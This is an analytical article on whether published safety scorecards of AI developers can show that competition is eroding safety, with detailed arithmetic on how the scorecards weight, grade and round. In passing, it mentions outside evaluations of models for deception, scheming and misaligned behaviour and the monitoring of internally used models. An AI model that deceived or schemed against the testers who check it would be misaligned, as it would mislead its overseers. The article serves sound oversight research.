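# Can external safety scorecards of AI companies show that competition is eroding safety?

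## The scorecards and the claim that competition erodes safety

Several organisations outside the AI industry publish ratings of how frontier developers handle safety. Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A scorecard is a published safety rating that covers several companies, and an edition is one dated release of a scorecard. An indicator is a single item on which graders assess a company, such as its bug bounties or its whistleblowing policy. A domain is a group of indicators with its own grade.

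Scorecards rate companies on how they test their models, guard them and decide on their release, though some graders also count benchmark results. Scorecards differ from tests of the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes one such test, the startup Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks of how models behave.

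Much of what graders read is the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its models. The research organisation METR proposed such policies in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the first one appeared that September, sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish one, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. Eight of the twelve set conditions for halting model development, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. A pause commitment is a promise to halt development or deployment if the required safeguards are not ready.

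The best-known scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long campaigned for action against catastrophic AI risk. For the latest edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using the American school scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0).

SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, rates only the companies' safety frameworks and gives its ratings as percentages. Its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve frameworks.

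AI Lab Watch was the project of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, who rated what companies were doing to avert catastrophic risks from advanced AI. He has discontinued it, and the Future of Life Institute says it was last updated on 15 September 2025.

### From October 2023 to the latest editions

An early attempt to grade frontier developers side by side came just before the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. On 27 October the British government published a list of 42 recommended practices in nine categories, and on the same day six companies released their safety policies at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, compared the policies with the list. Fifteen researchers gave a company two points for each practice its policy met, one point for a "maybe"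 and none for a failure, and at least two people scored or checked every item. Out of a possible 84 points, Anthropic got 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. The review's headline was that no company met more than 82% of best practices, but that figure is a share of points, because a "maybe" earned half marks.

Some of the deductions had little to do with how the companies handled their data or tested their models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost marks on responsible scaling because they had not yet published a policy on it, although both were preparing one. Anthropic lost marks on controls over training data because the reviewers thought it had misread the government's question as being only about user data. All six companies did meet the practice "Conduct research to advance AI safety", but the reviewers suspected that the government had worded it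 too vaguely.

Stein-Perlman, a co-author of that review, went on to run AI Lab Watch. SaferAI released its first ratings in October 2024, on a scale where a grade above 4 out of 5 meant strong risk management. All companies were still far from that, according to its announcement, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. Its 2025 round used percentages instead. Anthropic led with 35%, and no company did better than "weak". SaferAI last updated its ratings in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute dates its first Index, which covered six companies, to November 2024. Further editions followed in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026.

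### The claim under test

People who cite these scores as evidence about competition reason roughly as follows. A company that tests a model for three months may lose customers and investors to a rival that tests for one. This creates race pressure, which is the incentive to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. As race pressure grows, companies cut their precautions. Safety erosion is this fall in precautions over time. If the graders measure precautions, scores should fall as competition intensifies.

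*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, as saying that even companies with the best intentions want "to always rush out new products before the competitor does". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further in a comment that the institute published with the July 2026 edition, saying that the capabilities race had become "more extreme" and that companies had backed away from earlier safety commitments. Russell also sits on the panel that awards the grades, so the grades are not wholly independent of the belief that people use them to support.

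The argument also leaves out reputational pressure to improve safety, which the scorecards are meant to create. In its two-page summary, the Future of Life Institute concedes that competition may reward profits over safety, and explains that it publishes the grades to put companies' reputations at stake. Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors likewise hoped for a "race to the top". If this works, a company under heavy competitive pressure might improve on the items that graders check, and its score would rise while its ungraded precautions got worse.

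The scores still attract anyone who wants to measure erosion, because companies seldom publish what they spend on safety testing or how often a safety team has delayed a launch. The scores are public, are updated repeatedly, and cover largely the same companies each time. The Future of Life Institute encourages this use. It carried over 35 of the 37 indicators in its July 2026 edition from the previous one so that readers could follow how each company's practices evolve.

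### Four things a score might follow

"Safety" in these discussions can mean what a company does, promises, or discloses, or whether its precautions are adequate for the capability of its models. The AI Safety Index has domains that emphasize each of these meanings.

| Quantity | What it covers | Closest domain in the AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | The tests, security measures and release decisions that a company carries out | Risk Assessment, with its focus on "implemented assessments, not stated commitments" |
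| Promise | What the company has committed itself to doing | Safety Frameworks |
| Disclosure | What the company lets outsiders see | Information Sharing |
| Adequacy | Whether the precautions are enough for what the models can do | Existential Safety |

The scorecards only loosely match the claim that competition erodes safety. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor implementation. This problem affects every row of the table. The institute then averages all six domains into one overall score. SaferAI's subject is narrower, since Stelling and colleagues ask what each company promises to do in its framework.

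People most often confuse practice, which is what a company does for safety, with adequacy, which is whether that is enough. Consider an invented company, Larkfield, that spends 1,200 working hours testing every new model before release. In 2024 its best model does small tasks, and a specialist needs ten minutes to check one result, so the testers complete 7,200 checks. By 2026 the model carries out long projects and each check takes eight hours, so the testers complete only 150. Larkfield also protects its model files well enough to stop an ordinary criminal gang. That was enough in 2024, when nobody else would have bothered to steal them. But the 2026 model can break into computer networks, and foreign intelligence services would like a copy. Larkfield has cut nothing, and its framework and published reports haven't changed, but its precautions have gone from reasonable to thin.

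Something similar happened to real companies between the last two editions of the Index, whose evidence cutoffs were 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. A reviewer judging whether safety measures were adequate could reasonably have given the same testing and security a lower mark in June than in November. The Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already described a "widening gap between capability and safety", and such a gap can widen even if no company does less.

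On the definition above, Larkfield is not a case of competition eroding safety, because its precautions have not fallen. Someone who believes the claim could reply that without rivals Larkfield would have slowed down or hired more testers, so competition kept it from doing more for safety. That may well be right, but it is a different claim, about how fast capability grows relative to safety work. It would hold even if every company were taking more precautions each year, so evidence for it does not show that companies are cutting back.

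### What a change in a score consists of

When a company's score moves from one edition to the next, the movement can come from five places:

change in score = change in practice + change in disclosure + change in the scorecard's method + change in who grades and how strictly + noise

Each term on the right is the number of points it adds to or subtracts from the score. The claim about competition concerns only the practice term.

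The disclosure term covers changes in how much a company reveals about things it does anyway. It also covers rewritten promises, because graders see them as published text; whether the company then behaves differently belongs under the practice term. Disclosure can change for reasons unrelated to a company's attitude to safety. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Whether a company answers the Institute's survey may also matter. Kulp reported that Meta was the only American company that did not answer it in December 2025. For the July 2026 edition, Meta answered and xAI, which had answered before, did not. Meta's overall score rose from 1.10 to 1.32 and xAI's fell from 1.17 to 0.65. Neither change can be attributed to practice alone, although the survey may not be the cause. Reviewers also credited Meta with strong threat modelling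 in its framework, and they criticised xAI over reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of minors.

The method changed between the same two editions when the Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. The graders changed when Robert Trager, an Oxford governance researcher, joined the panel. Grading drift can occur even when the panel's members stay the same, if they become stricter or more lenient towards the same practice. Larkfield's trouble would count as grading drift, since reviewers who expect more testing of a more capable model will give a lower mark to the 1,200 hours that once satisfied them. Noise is whatever remains, such as the effect of a reviewer overlooking a document.

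A reader of the scorecard sees only the left-hand side. A fall of 0.2 could come entirely from worse practice, or it could combine a gain of 0.1 in practice with a loss of 0.3 from stricter grading, and the reader can't tell which from the scores alone. Anyone who attributes a fall to worse practice therefore has to show, from other evidence, that the remaining terms are small. The sum is also a simplification, since the terms affect one another. For example, a company that discloses a bad practice may lose points it would have kept by not disclosing it.

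### Why follow the same companies over time

In statistics, a panel is a set of data that follows the same companies over several dates. It can show more than a single ranking or a comparison of two rankings. For example, Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth place in the December 2025 edition to sixth in July 2026 even though its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell further.

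Following one company also removes whatever is constant about it. The French company Mistral releases open-weight models, which customers can download and modify, and it objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Index penalises this approach. If Mistral is right, its score of 0.33 is too low as a measure of its safety. But the penalty would be much the same in the next edition, and a comparison of Mistral with itself would largely cancel it. (Mistral entered the Index only in 2026, so no such comparison exists yet.)

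Tracking several companies over time also helps in interpreting changes that affect all of them at once. If eight scores drop together, stricter reviewers are a more likely explanation than eight separate decisions to cut testing. But race pressure may also rise for all companies at once, which would produce the same pattern. It is more informative when companies' scores diverge under the same method and graders.

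### The July 2026 edition

News outlets presented the July 2026 edition as evidence of a retreat. Axios wrote that the voluntary safety system built by the AI companies "has begun eroding", and WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". Both relied on the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pause commitments. Some did so through a competitor clause in their frameworks, which lets a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

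The top scores barely changed from the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 results. Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66, a C+ both times, and Google DeepMind went from 2.08 to 2.01. OpenAI went from 2.31 to 2.28, which lowered its letter grade because a C+ starts at 2.3.

Anthropic's total score stayed flat, but all six of its domain grades changed, with four rising and two falling. Its Safety Frameworks grade rose from C+ to B-, even though a reviewer in the same edition judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Both assessments can be right, because a framework can become more thorough while its central promise becomes weaker. According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found Anthropic's framework the most detailed of all, with defined thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports.

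The reviewers found the retreat by reading frameworks, and anyone can check it by comparing successive versions. The finding is about promises, and an unchanged overall score does not refute it. It also does not show whether Anthropic tested its models less thoroughly in June 2026 than in November 2025. The most relevant result on that question is the fall in the company's Risk Assessment grade from B to C+, but any of the five terms could have caused it.

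## How the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index produces a grade

OpenAI received a C, a score of 2.28, in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. This edition, called Summer 2026 on the Future of Life Institute's home page, is still the newest listed there. The institute's staff collected evidence on OpenAI, reviewers read it and gave the company a letter grade in each domain, and the institute averaged the results twice to get 2.28. Several of these steps can change the score even if the company's safety practice stays the same.

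### Companies and indicators

The Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were. It looked at the 11 April 2026 rankings on Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and at whether each company was still investing in frontier systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company had sustained its investment in research.

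The institute asks reviewers to grade companies against absolute standards, not to rank them, so OpenAI's grade should not depend on who else is in the Index. But reviewers see all nine companies side by side, and some of the published comments are comparative. The report calls Z.ai, for instance, "more transparent than its Chinese peers". If reviewers grade partly by comparison, adding a weak company such as Mistral could make OpenAI look slightly better.

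Each of the six domains has an equal share of the overall score. An indicator's share therefore depends on how many others are in its domain:

share of overall score = 1/6 × 1/(number of indicators in the domain)

The last column of the table gives this share for a reviewer who weights the indicators within a domain evenly.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover | Share of each indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
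| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and review, bug bounties | 1/36 (2.8%) |
| Current Harms | 9 | Four sets of safety benchmarks, fine-tuning safeguards, watermarks, privacy, incidents, military use | 1/54 (1.9%) |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How the published framework identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy for extreme risks, monitoring of models used internally, safety research, support for outside researchers | 1/24 (4.2%) |
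| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Company structure, plus three indicators on whistleblowing | 1/24 (4.2%) |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Published instructions and behaviour specifications for models, voluntary pledges, incident reporting, positions on regulation | 1/60 (1.7%) |

A company that improves from F to A on one indicator gains 4 points on that indicator. This raises its overall score by 0.17 (4/24) if the indicator belongs to Safety Frameworks, but by 0.07 (4/60) if it belongs to Information Sharing.

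The institute does not present these shares as a judgment of importance, and some would be strange if read that way. The three whistleblowing indicators together make up one eighth of the overall score. Dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network, make up one thirty-sixth. A company could therefore raise its score more by improving its whistleblowing policy than by starting to test for dangerous capabilities. Information Sharing also includes an indicator for answering the institute's own survey and another for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Neither is the kind of precaution that competition is claimed to erode.

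The number of indicators can also change. Current Harms had seven in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition, so each was worth 1/42 of the overall grade. When the institute added two more, each of the original seven counted for less, but the domain's weight stayed the same.

Risk Assessment, the domain closest to practice, accounts for a sixth of the total score. If worse testing lowered a company's Risk Assessment grade from B to C, its overall score would fall by only 0.17, and an improvement in another domain could offset the drop.

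### Collecting the evidence

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute's staff searched for material published up to 3 June. Most of it came from the companies: system cards (reports on a model's abilities and tests), research papers, policy documents and interviews with executives. The staff added benchmark results, press reports and assessments by outside research groups. They say they used the same search protocols and standards of evidence for every company.

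On 20 April they also emailed each company a survey to fill gaps in the public record, and five of the nine answered. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about models that a company uses internally, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. (The institute gives the total as 35, but these numbers add up to 34.) Two questions cover outside testers in more detail than before, including whether they have financial or governance ties to the company or depend on it for business.

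The staff then arranged the evidence in grading sheets, one per domain. For each indicator, a sheet has a definition, a reason for including it and a column of evidence for each company. Where laws or codes of practice cover the same subject, the staff summarised them, but only as background. The sheets also describe Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies publish fewer voluntary commitments and may instead follow official standards or draft rules. Reviewers decide for themselves how much credit a company deserves for following such a rule.

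A company's grade draws on evidence about more than one model. For xAI, the Risk Assessment sheet covers Grok 4.1, the benchmark tables cover Grok 4.3, and the fine-tuning evidence covers Grok 4.2. Anthropic's Risk Assessment column covers Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic described as less capable than Claude Mythos Preview. The indicator for dangerous capability evaluations focuses on released models because too little is public about the models companies use only internally. It would therefore probably miss careless testing of an internal model.

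Some of the evidence is also missing. Meta's model Muse Spark had no results on any of the four sets of benchmarks in Current Harms, but reviewers still had to grade Meta, and the result was a D-. If a reviewer weighted the remaining five indicators equally, each would count for 1/30 of Meta's overall score, compared with 1/54 for a company with full results.

Google's column lists Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on BBQ, a test of social discrimination, as 0.00. BBQ is one of five tests in a Stanford benchmark called HELM Safety, and the sheet lists Gemini's average on that benchmark as 0.87, which is the average of the other four tests. A true zero on BBQ would lower the average to 0.70, so the 0.00 almost certainly stands for a missing result, though a hurried reviewer could have read it as the worst possible score.

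The cut-off date applies to the grading sheets, not the whole report. The institute's introduction discusses events from later in June, such as the US government's order suspending Anthropic's Fable 5 model, so not everything in the report was necessarily evidence for the grades.

### One indicator for two companies

For "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing", one of the six indicators in Risk Assessment, reviewers had to judge whether outsiders tested a model before its release, how much access the testers got, and how independent they were. The table summarises the evidence the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both answered the survey.

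| | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, the American and British government AI institutes, and individual experts who attacked the model | The British government's AI Security Institute |
| Subjects | Deception and scheming, biology, cybersecurity | Cybersecurity, misaligned behaviour |
| Access | Versions without the usual refusals; over two weeks for the longest test | Pre-release versions, including the model's written reasoning |
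| Money and other ties | Offers payment to all testers, though some decline; names those without financial ties | Not specified |
| Publication | Testers need approval to publish pre-release results | Testers may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Timing | After broad internal use of the model | Not specified |

OpenAI's column is longer than Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI answered more of the questions. It lists five named organisations to Anthropic's one, and more subjects, which makes it look better, but one of the extra answers counts against OpenAI. Outside tests that finish only after the company's staff have been using the model widely cannot prevent harm from that internal use. The institute later recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before it begins. The sheet doesn't show when Anthropic's outside testing took place, so a reviewer has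 to decide whether to treat "not specified" as neutral or as a bad sign.

OpenAI and Anthropic both received a C+ in Risk Assessment. OpenAI's underlying score was slightly higher, which the institute attributes to OpenAI's broader tests and more varied outside testers. One reviewer preferred Anthropic's evaluations of scheming, misalignment and the ability to do AI research without supervision. Reviewers also commented on Anthropic's "minimal external footprint".

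With even weights, a company that cut its outside testing from B level to C level would lose 1/6 of a point on the domain score and 1/36 of a point, or about 0.03, on the overall score. Someone studying erosion would learn far more from a shorter list of testers in the next edition's grading sheet than from that change in the overall score.

The sheets are also more reliable than the summary at the front of the report. In its findings, the institute describes OpenAI as the only company to disclose how outside testing relates to internal use, but the grading sheet records that Meta's outside tests finished before broad internal use. The institute also credits Meta in the findings with bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks, while the sheet lists Meta's programme as covering only privacy and security problems. To cite a particular practice, it is safer to check the sheet and, if possible,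 the company document behind it.

### How reviewers turn evidence into letters

The seven reviewers received the sheets on 3 June. Five are university researchers in AI or computer science: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. The others are the governance researcher Robert Trager and Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode. The Future of Life Institute says it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

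Reviewers read all the evidence in a domain and give each company one letter grade for that domain, using a written scale as a guide. They do not grade individual indicators. In Risk Assessment, an A means comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review and no serious potential for harm. A C means partial assessments with little outside input and serious harms "mostly controlled". An F means no credible assessment and uncontrolled serious harm.

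Each letter grade combines several criteria, so a reviewer has to decide which count for more when they point to different grades. OpenAI, for example, had extensive outside testing, which fits a B or better, but no independent expert had reviewed the company's own evaluations, as an A requires.

The institute intends the standards to be absolute, so that a company's size or country makes no difference. Grading can still drift over time, partly because of how the standards are worded. "State-of-the-art" evaluations are more demanding in 2026 than they were in 2024, and whether serious harms are under control depends on what the model can do.

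Two of the six indicators in Risk Assessment barely distinguished the companies. No company had commissioned an independent review of its safety evaluations, according to the sheet, and none had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model. In such a trial, people attempt a dangerous task with and without AI, to measure how much the model helps them. Anthropic had run two uplift trials for Opus 4.6 but none for Opus 4.7. The claim that competition is eroding safety is about changes in practice like this one, which is visible in the evidence but not in the grade. The change does not prove erosion, since Anthropic may have seen less need to repeat the trials on a model weaker than Mythos Preview.

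Reviewers also choose their own weights within a domain. Suppose two reviewers agree completely about the invented company Larkfield: its three indicators for internal testing deserve an A (4.0) and its three for outside testing deserve a D (1.0). With even weights the domain would come to 2.5. But one reviewer thinks internal testing matters most and gives it three quarters of the weight:

0.75 × 4.0 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 3.25, a B

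The other gives three quarters to outside testing:

0.25 × 4.0 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.75, a C-

The reviewers agree on every fact about Larkfield, but their grades differ by more than a full letter. The institute allows this so that experts can emphasise what they consider most critical. But a reviewer can also change emphasis between editions, perhaps after a year when outside testing was in the news, and Larkfield's grade would change as a result.

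The institute assigns reviewers to domains by expertise, so not every reviewer grades every domain. It averages the grades within each domain, but its description of the method does not say how many reviewers graded each one. The fewer reviewers a domain has, the more each one's grade affects a company's overall score. If three people graded Existential Safety and six graded Current Harms, each Existential Safety grade would count for 1/18 of the overall score and each Current Harms grade for 1/36.

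A small change in one reviewer's grade can move a company's overall score. Neighbouring letter grades are usually 0.3 points apart, so if one of five reviewers in a domain lowers OpenAI from C+ to C, its domain score falls by 0.06 and its overall score by 0.01. Since the previous edition, OpenAI's overall score has fallen by 0.03, which three such changes would be enough to produce, and Anthropic's has fallen by 0.01, which would take only one.

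The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened. It publishes averages and some of the reviewers' comments. Averages can hide deep disagreement, since two Bs and two Ds average 2.0, the same as four Cs. Without the individual grades, a reader cannot calculate a margin of error, see whether a decline came from one reviewer or all of them, or work out what the scores would have been without a new panel member. Confidentiality may well help reviewers grade frankly, but the institute could preserve it and still publish the number of graders and the spread of their grades for each domain.

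### From scores to published letters

The institute averages the reviewers' grades into six domain scores, averages those into an overall score, and converts the results back into letters. For example, a B- corresponds to 2.7, a C+ to 2.3, a C to 2.0 and a C- to 1.7. Anthropic got a C+ for 2.66, although that score is much closer to a B-. The institute evidently rounds down, so a company must reach a letter's value to receive it. In December, it likewise gave Alibaba Cloud a D- for 0.98, because a D starts at 1.0.

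In the July 2026 edition, six of the nine companies would have received a higher letter grade if the Future of Life Institute had rounded to the nearest letter. The table lists the institute's published scores and letters alongside the nearest letter. The last column gives the average of each company's six domain letters, in an attempt to reconstruct the overall score.

| Company | Overall score | Published letter | Nearest letter | Average of domain letters |
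|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.12 |

The institute announced that three companies had failed. That number depends partly on rounding down, a legitimate convention. If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter, only Mistral would have failed.

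The report is inconsistent about OpenAI's letter grade. The main table and the two-page summary give the company a C, as does Axios, but in the text of the results section the Future of Life Institute calls the same score of 2.28 a C+. The C is the better letter to cite because it fits the rounding rule. Citing the number is better still, since the institute's web page for the edition describes a simpler scale without pluses and minuses.

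The last column shows why nobody can recover the overall scores from the domain letters. OpenAI's letters were C+, C, C+, D+, C and B-, in the order of the domains in the first table. Converted back into numbers, they give

(2.3 + 2.0 + 2.3 + 1.3 + 2.0 + 2.7) / 6 = 2.10

which is 0.18 below the published 2.28. The averages fall short for all nine companies, which suggests that the institute rounds the domain letters down as well. In that case a C+ in Risk Assessment could be anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and OpenAI's six letters are compatible with any overall score from 2.10 to just under 2.45. For Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the averages even reverse the published order.

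The scorecards publish only letter grades for each domain, so anyone tracking a single domain can only estimate how much its score changed. If the institute rounded down both times, Anthropic's fall from B to C+ in Risk Assessment was a drop of between 0.3 and 1.0 in the underlying score, so the decline could have been small or serious. It lowered Anthropic's overall score by between 0.05 and 0.17, and gains in other domains offset nearly all of that.

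An F can conceal more change than any other grade because it covers every score from 0 to just under 0.7. A company could do nothing in a domain in one edition, score 0.6 in the next, and get an F in that domain both times, although its overall score would rise by 0.1.

### Limits that the institute acknowledges

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges several weaknesses, including that it cannot verify what companies report about themselves and has to assume that official documents are truthful. It calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. For example, if OpenAI reports that a tester had more than two weeks with a model, that claim goes into the grading sheet unverified.

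The index leaves out some important precautions because the evidence for them is not public. The institute gives the example of what companies spend to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The index looks instead at how companies assess their models' hacking abilities, so if Larkfield halved its spending on protecting its weights, no indicator would directly measure the cut. The institute also expects the index to undervalue safety culture, which produces few documents.

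According to the AI Safety Index, good benchmark results in the Current Harms domain are a minimum, and the domain probably understates real harm. Benchmarks miss much of the damage that people attribute to chatbots, such as psychosis or a decline in independent thinking, and such harms are hard to compare across companies.

The last limits concern the panel. Seven people cannot cover every relevant specialism, and the institute accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgments. It also acknowledges that letting experts choose their own weights makes it harder to keep grading consistent across reviewers and domains. That may be reasonable for a single edition, since an expert could notice something a fixed formula would miss. But comparing editions depends much more on consistency, so letting experts choose their weights makes small changes in a score hard to interpret.

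## How SaferAI and AI Lab Watch produce a percentage

The Future of Life Institute lets its reviewers decide how much each indicator counts, whereas SaferAI fixes the weights in advance and publishes them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) gives a score, the reasoning behind it, any relevant quotations and suggestions for improvement for each of the 780 combinations of twelve companies and 65 criteria. A reader can therefore trace a percentage back to the sentences it is based on. AI Lab Watch also gave percentages, but they depended on one person's judgment.

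The paper's scores predate SaferAI's July 2026 update. Its scores for Anthropic are based on version 2.2 of the company's framework, from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

### What earns a mark

SaferAI groups its criteria (its term for indicators) into four dimensions (its term for domains), each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company finds risks and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results should trigger stronger safeguards. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

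The researchers took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They knew that AI companies, which have much less experience, would fall well short. A score of 34% therefore measures a company against an ideal and may still be good by the AI industry's standards.

Criteria within a dimension differ greatly in weight. Covering the risks known from the research literature is worth 5% of the total score, and explaining any omissions is worth another 5%. A promise not to interfere with outside testers' findings is worth less than 0.2%. None of the twelve companies made that promise, and making it would not visibly change a company's score.

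For each criterion, a company gets one of seven marks. It gets 0% if its framework has nothing on the subject, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for limited information, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail with minor gaps, 90% for comprehensive treatment and 100% for exemplary treatment. The steps are smaller at the ends of the scale because the researchers wanted to distinguish a bare mention from no mention. Between 25% and 75%, the smallest change they can record is 25 percentage points.

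Several of SaferAI's descriptions of these marks confusingly refer to "implementation", although the graders only read what a company has written, so a company could get 100% without implementing anything. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) repeated this confusion when it said that 100% meant a company had implemented its safeguards in an exemplary way.

Graders give lower marks for discretionary wording, such as "we may consider" instead of "we will", because outsiders cannot hold a company to something it only might do. But graders also consider other factors, so firmer wording does not always earn a higher score. On the criterion for halting development when safeguards are inadequate, xAI got 50% although it wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". Amazon wrote that it "will not deploy" a model without appropriate safeguards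 but got 25%, because it did not promise to stop developing the model and left unclear whether "deploy" included internal use.

One researcher gave the initial scores in three dimensions, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This probably removed many errors. But the reviewers started from their colleagues' scores, so the process does not show how often two people scoring independently would agree.

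SaferAI also helped G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came third. The researchers disclose SaferAI's help, and a reader can check G42's marks against the published quotations.

### From one criterion to Anthropic's 34%

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company is willing to accept. One of SaferAI's criteria requires a company to state its tolerance clearly for each type of risk, in words if not in numbers. For example, the researchers suggest expressing it as economic damage for cyberattacks and as the number of deaths for chemical and biological weapons.

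Anthropic wrote in its framework that it would keep risks below "acceptable levels" but did not define them. It did describe capabilities that would require stronger safeguards, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make biological or nuclear weapons. The graders treated these descriptions as an implicit risk tolerance and gave Anthropic 25%. They gave Meta 75% for listing the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The graders wanted Meta to explain how much damage would count as widespread.

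Two related criteria require a company to attach probabilities to its tolerance and to express it fully in numbers. Anthropic got 0% on both, and the three criteria count equally:

(25 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 8.3%

This result makes up 80% of the mark for setting a risk tolerance. The other 20% depends on how the company chose its tolerance, for instance whether it consulted the public or regulators. Anthropic got nothing for that:

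0.80 × 8.3 + 0.20 × 0 = 6.7%

Setting a tolerance makes up 35% of risk analysis and evaluation. The remaining 65% is for putting the tolerance into operation through thresholds and required safeguards, where Anthropic got 29%:

0.35 × 6.7 + 0.65 × 29 = 21%

The last step is to average the four dimensions:

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34%

Averaging the dimensions before rounding them gives about 34.7%. That is probably why Anthropic's score is 35% in an appendix to the paper and in the ratings SaferAI announced in 2025. A one-point change between editions could be due to rounding alone.

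Anyone can repeat this calculation, unlike the one behind a score in the AI Safety Index. A single criterion has little effect on the total. For example, stating a risk tolerance in words counts for 2.3%, so Anthropic would have gained only 1.2 points by doing it as well as Meta.

### What a weaker promise costs

The same arithmetic gives the price of abandoning a pause commitment. Halting development when safeguards are inadequate counts for 20% of putting the tolerance into operation, which is 65% of a dimension worth 25% of the total:

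0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25%

Anthropic got 50% on this criterion. If it had deleted the commitment and changed nothing else, its total would have fallen by 1.6 points, from about 34.7% to 33.1%.

Competitor clauses affect the total even less. SaferAI considers them when it scores whether a company justifies its safeguards as sufficient for the risk, a criterion that also carries 3.25% of the weight. The researchers want that judgment to be independent of how much risk other companies accept. Anthropic scored 10% on this criterion, partly because it had reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. A lower score on the criterion could therefore take only 0.3 points off Anthropic's total.

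Changing the wording throughout a framework can lower a company's score far more. Suppose that Larkfield, the invented company from earlier, gets 50% on every criterion. Its lawyers then replace "will" with "may" on every page, and the graders lower each mark by one step to 25%. Larkfield's total falls by half, although it has not cancelled any tests. The lawyers might have made the change because of competitors, or because California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

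The total therefore changes a lot when the general tone changes, but only a little when a company drops one important promise. The individual criteria and the quotations beneath them are a better place to start looking for safety erosion.

### Results for twelve companies

Cohere had the lowest overall score, 8%, and Anthropic the highest. The median was 18%.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk identification |
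|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
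| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
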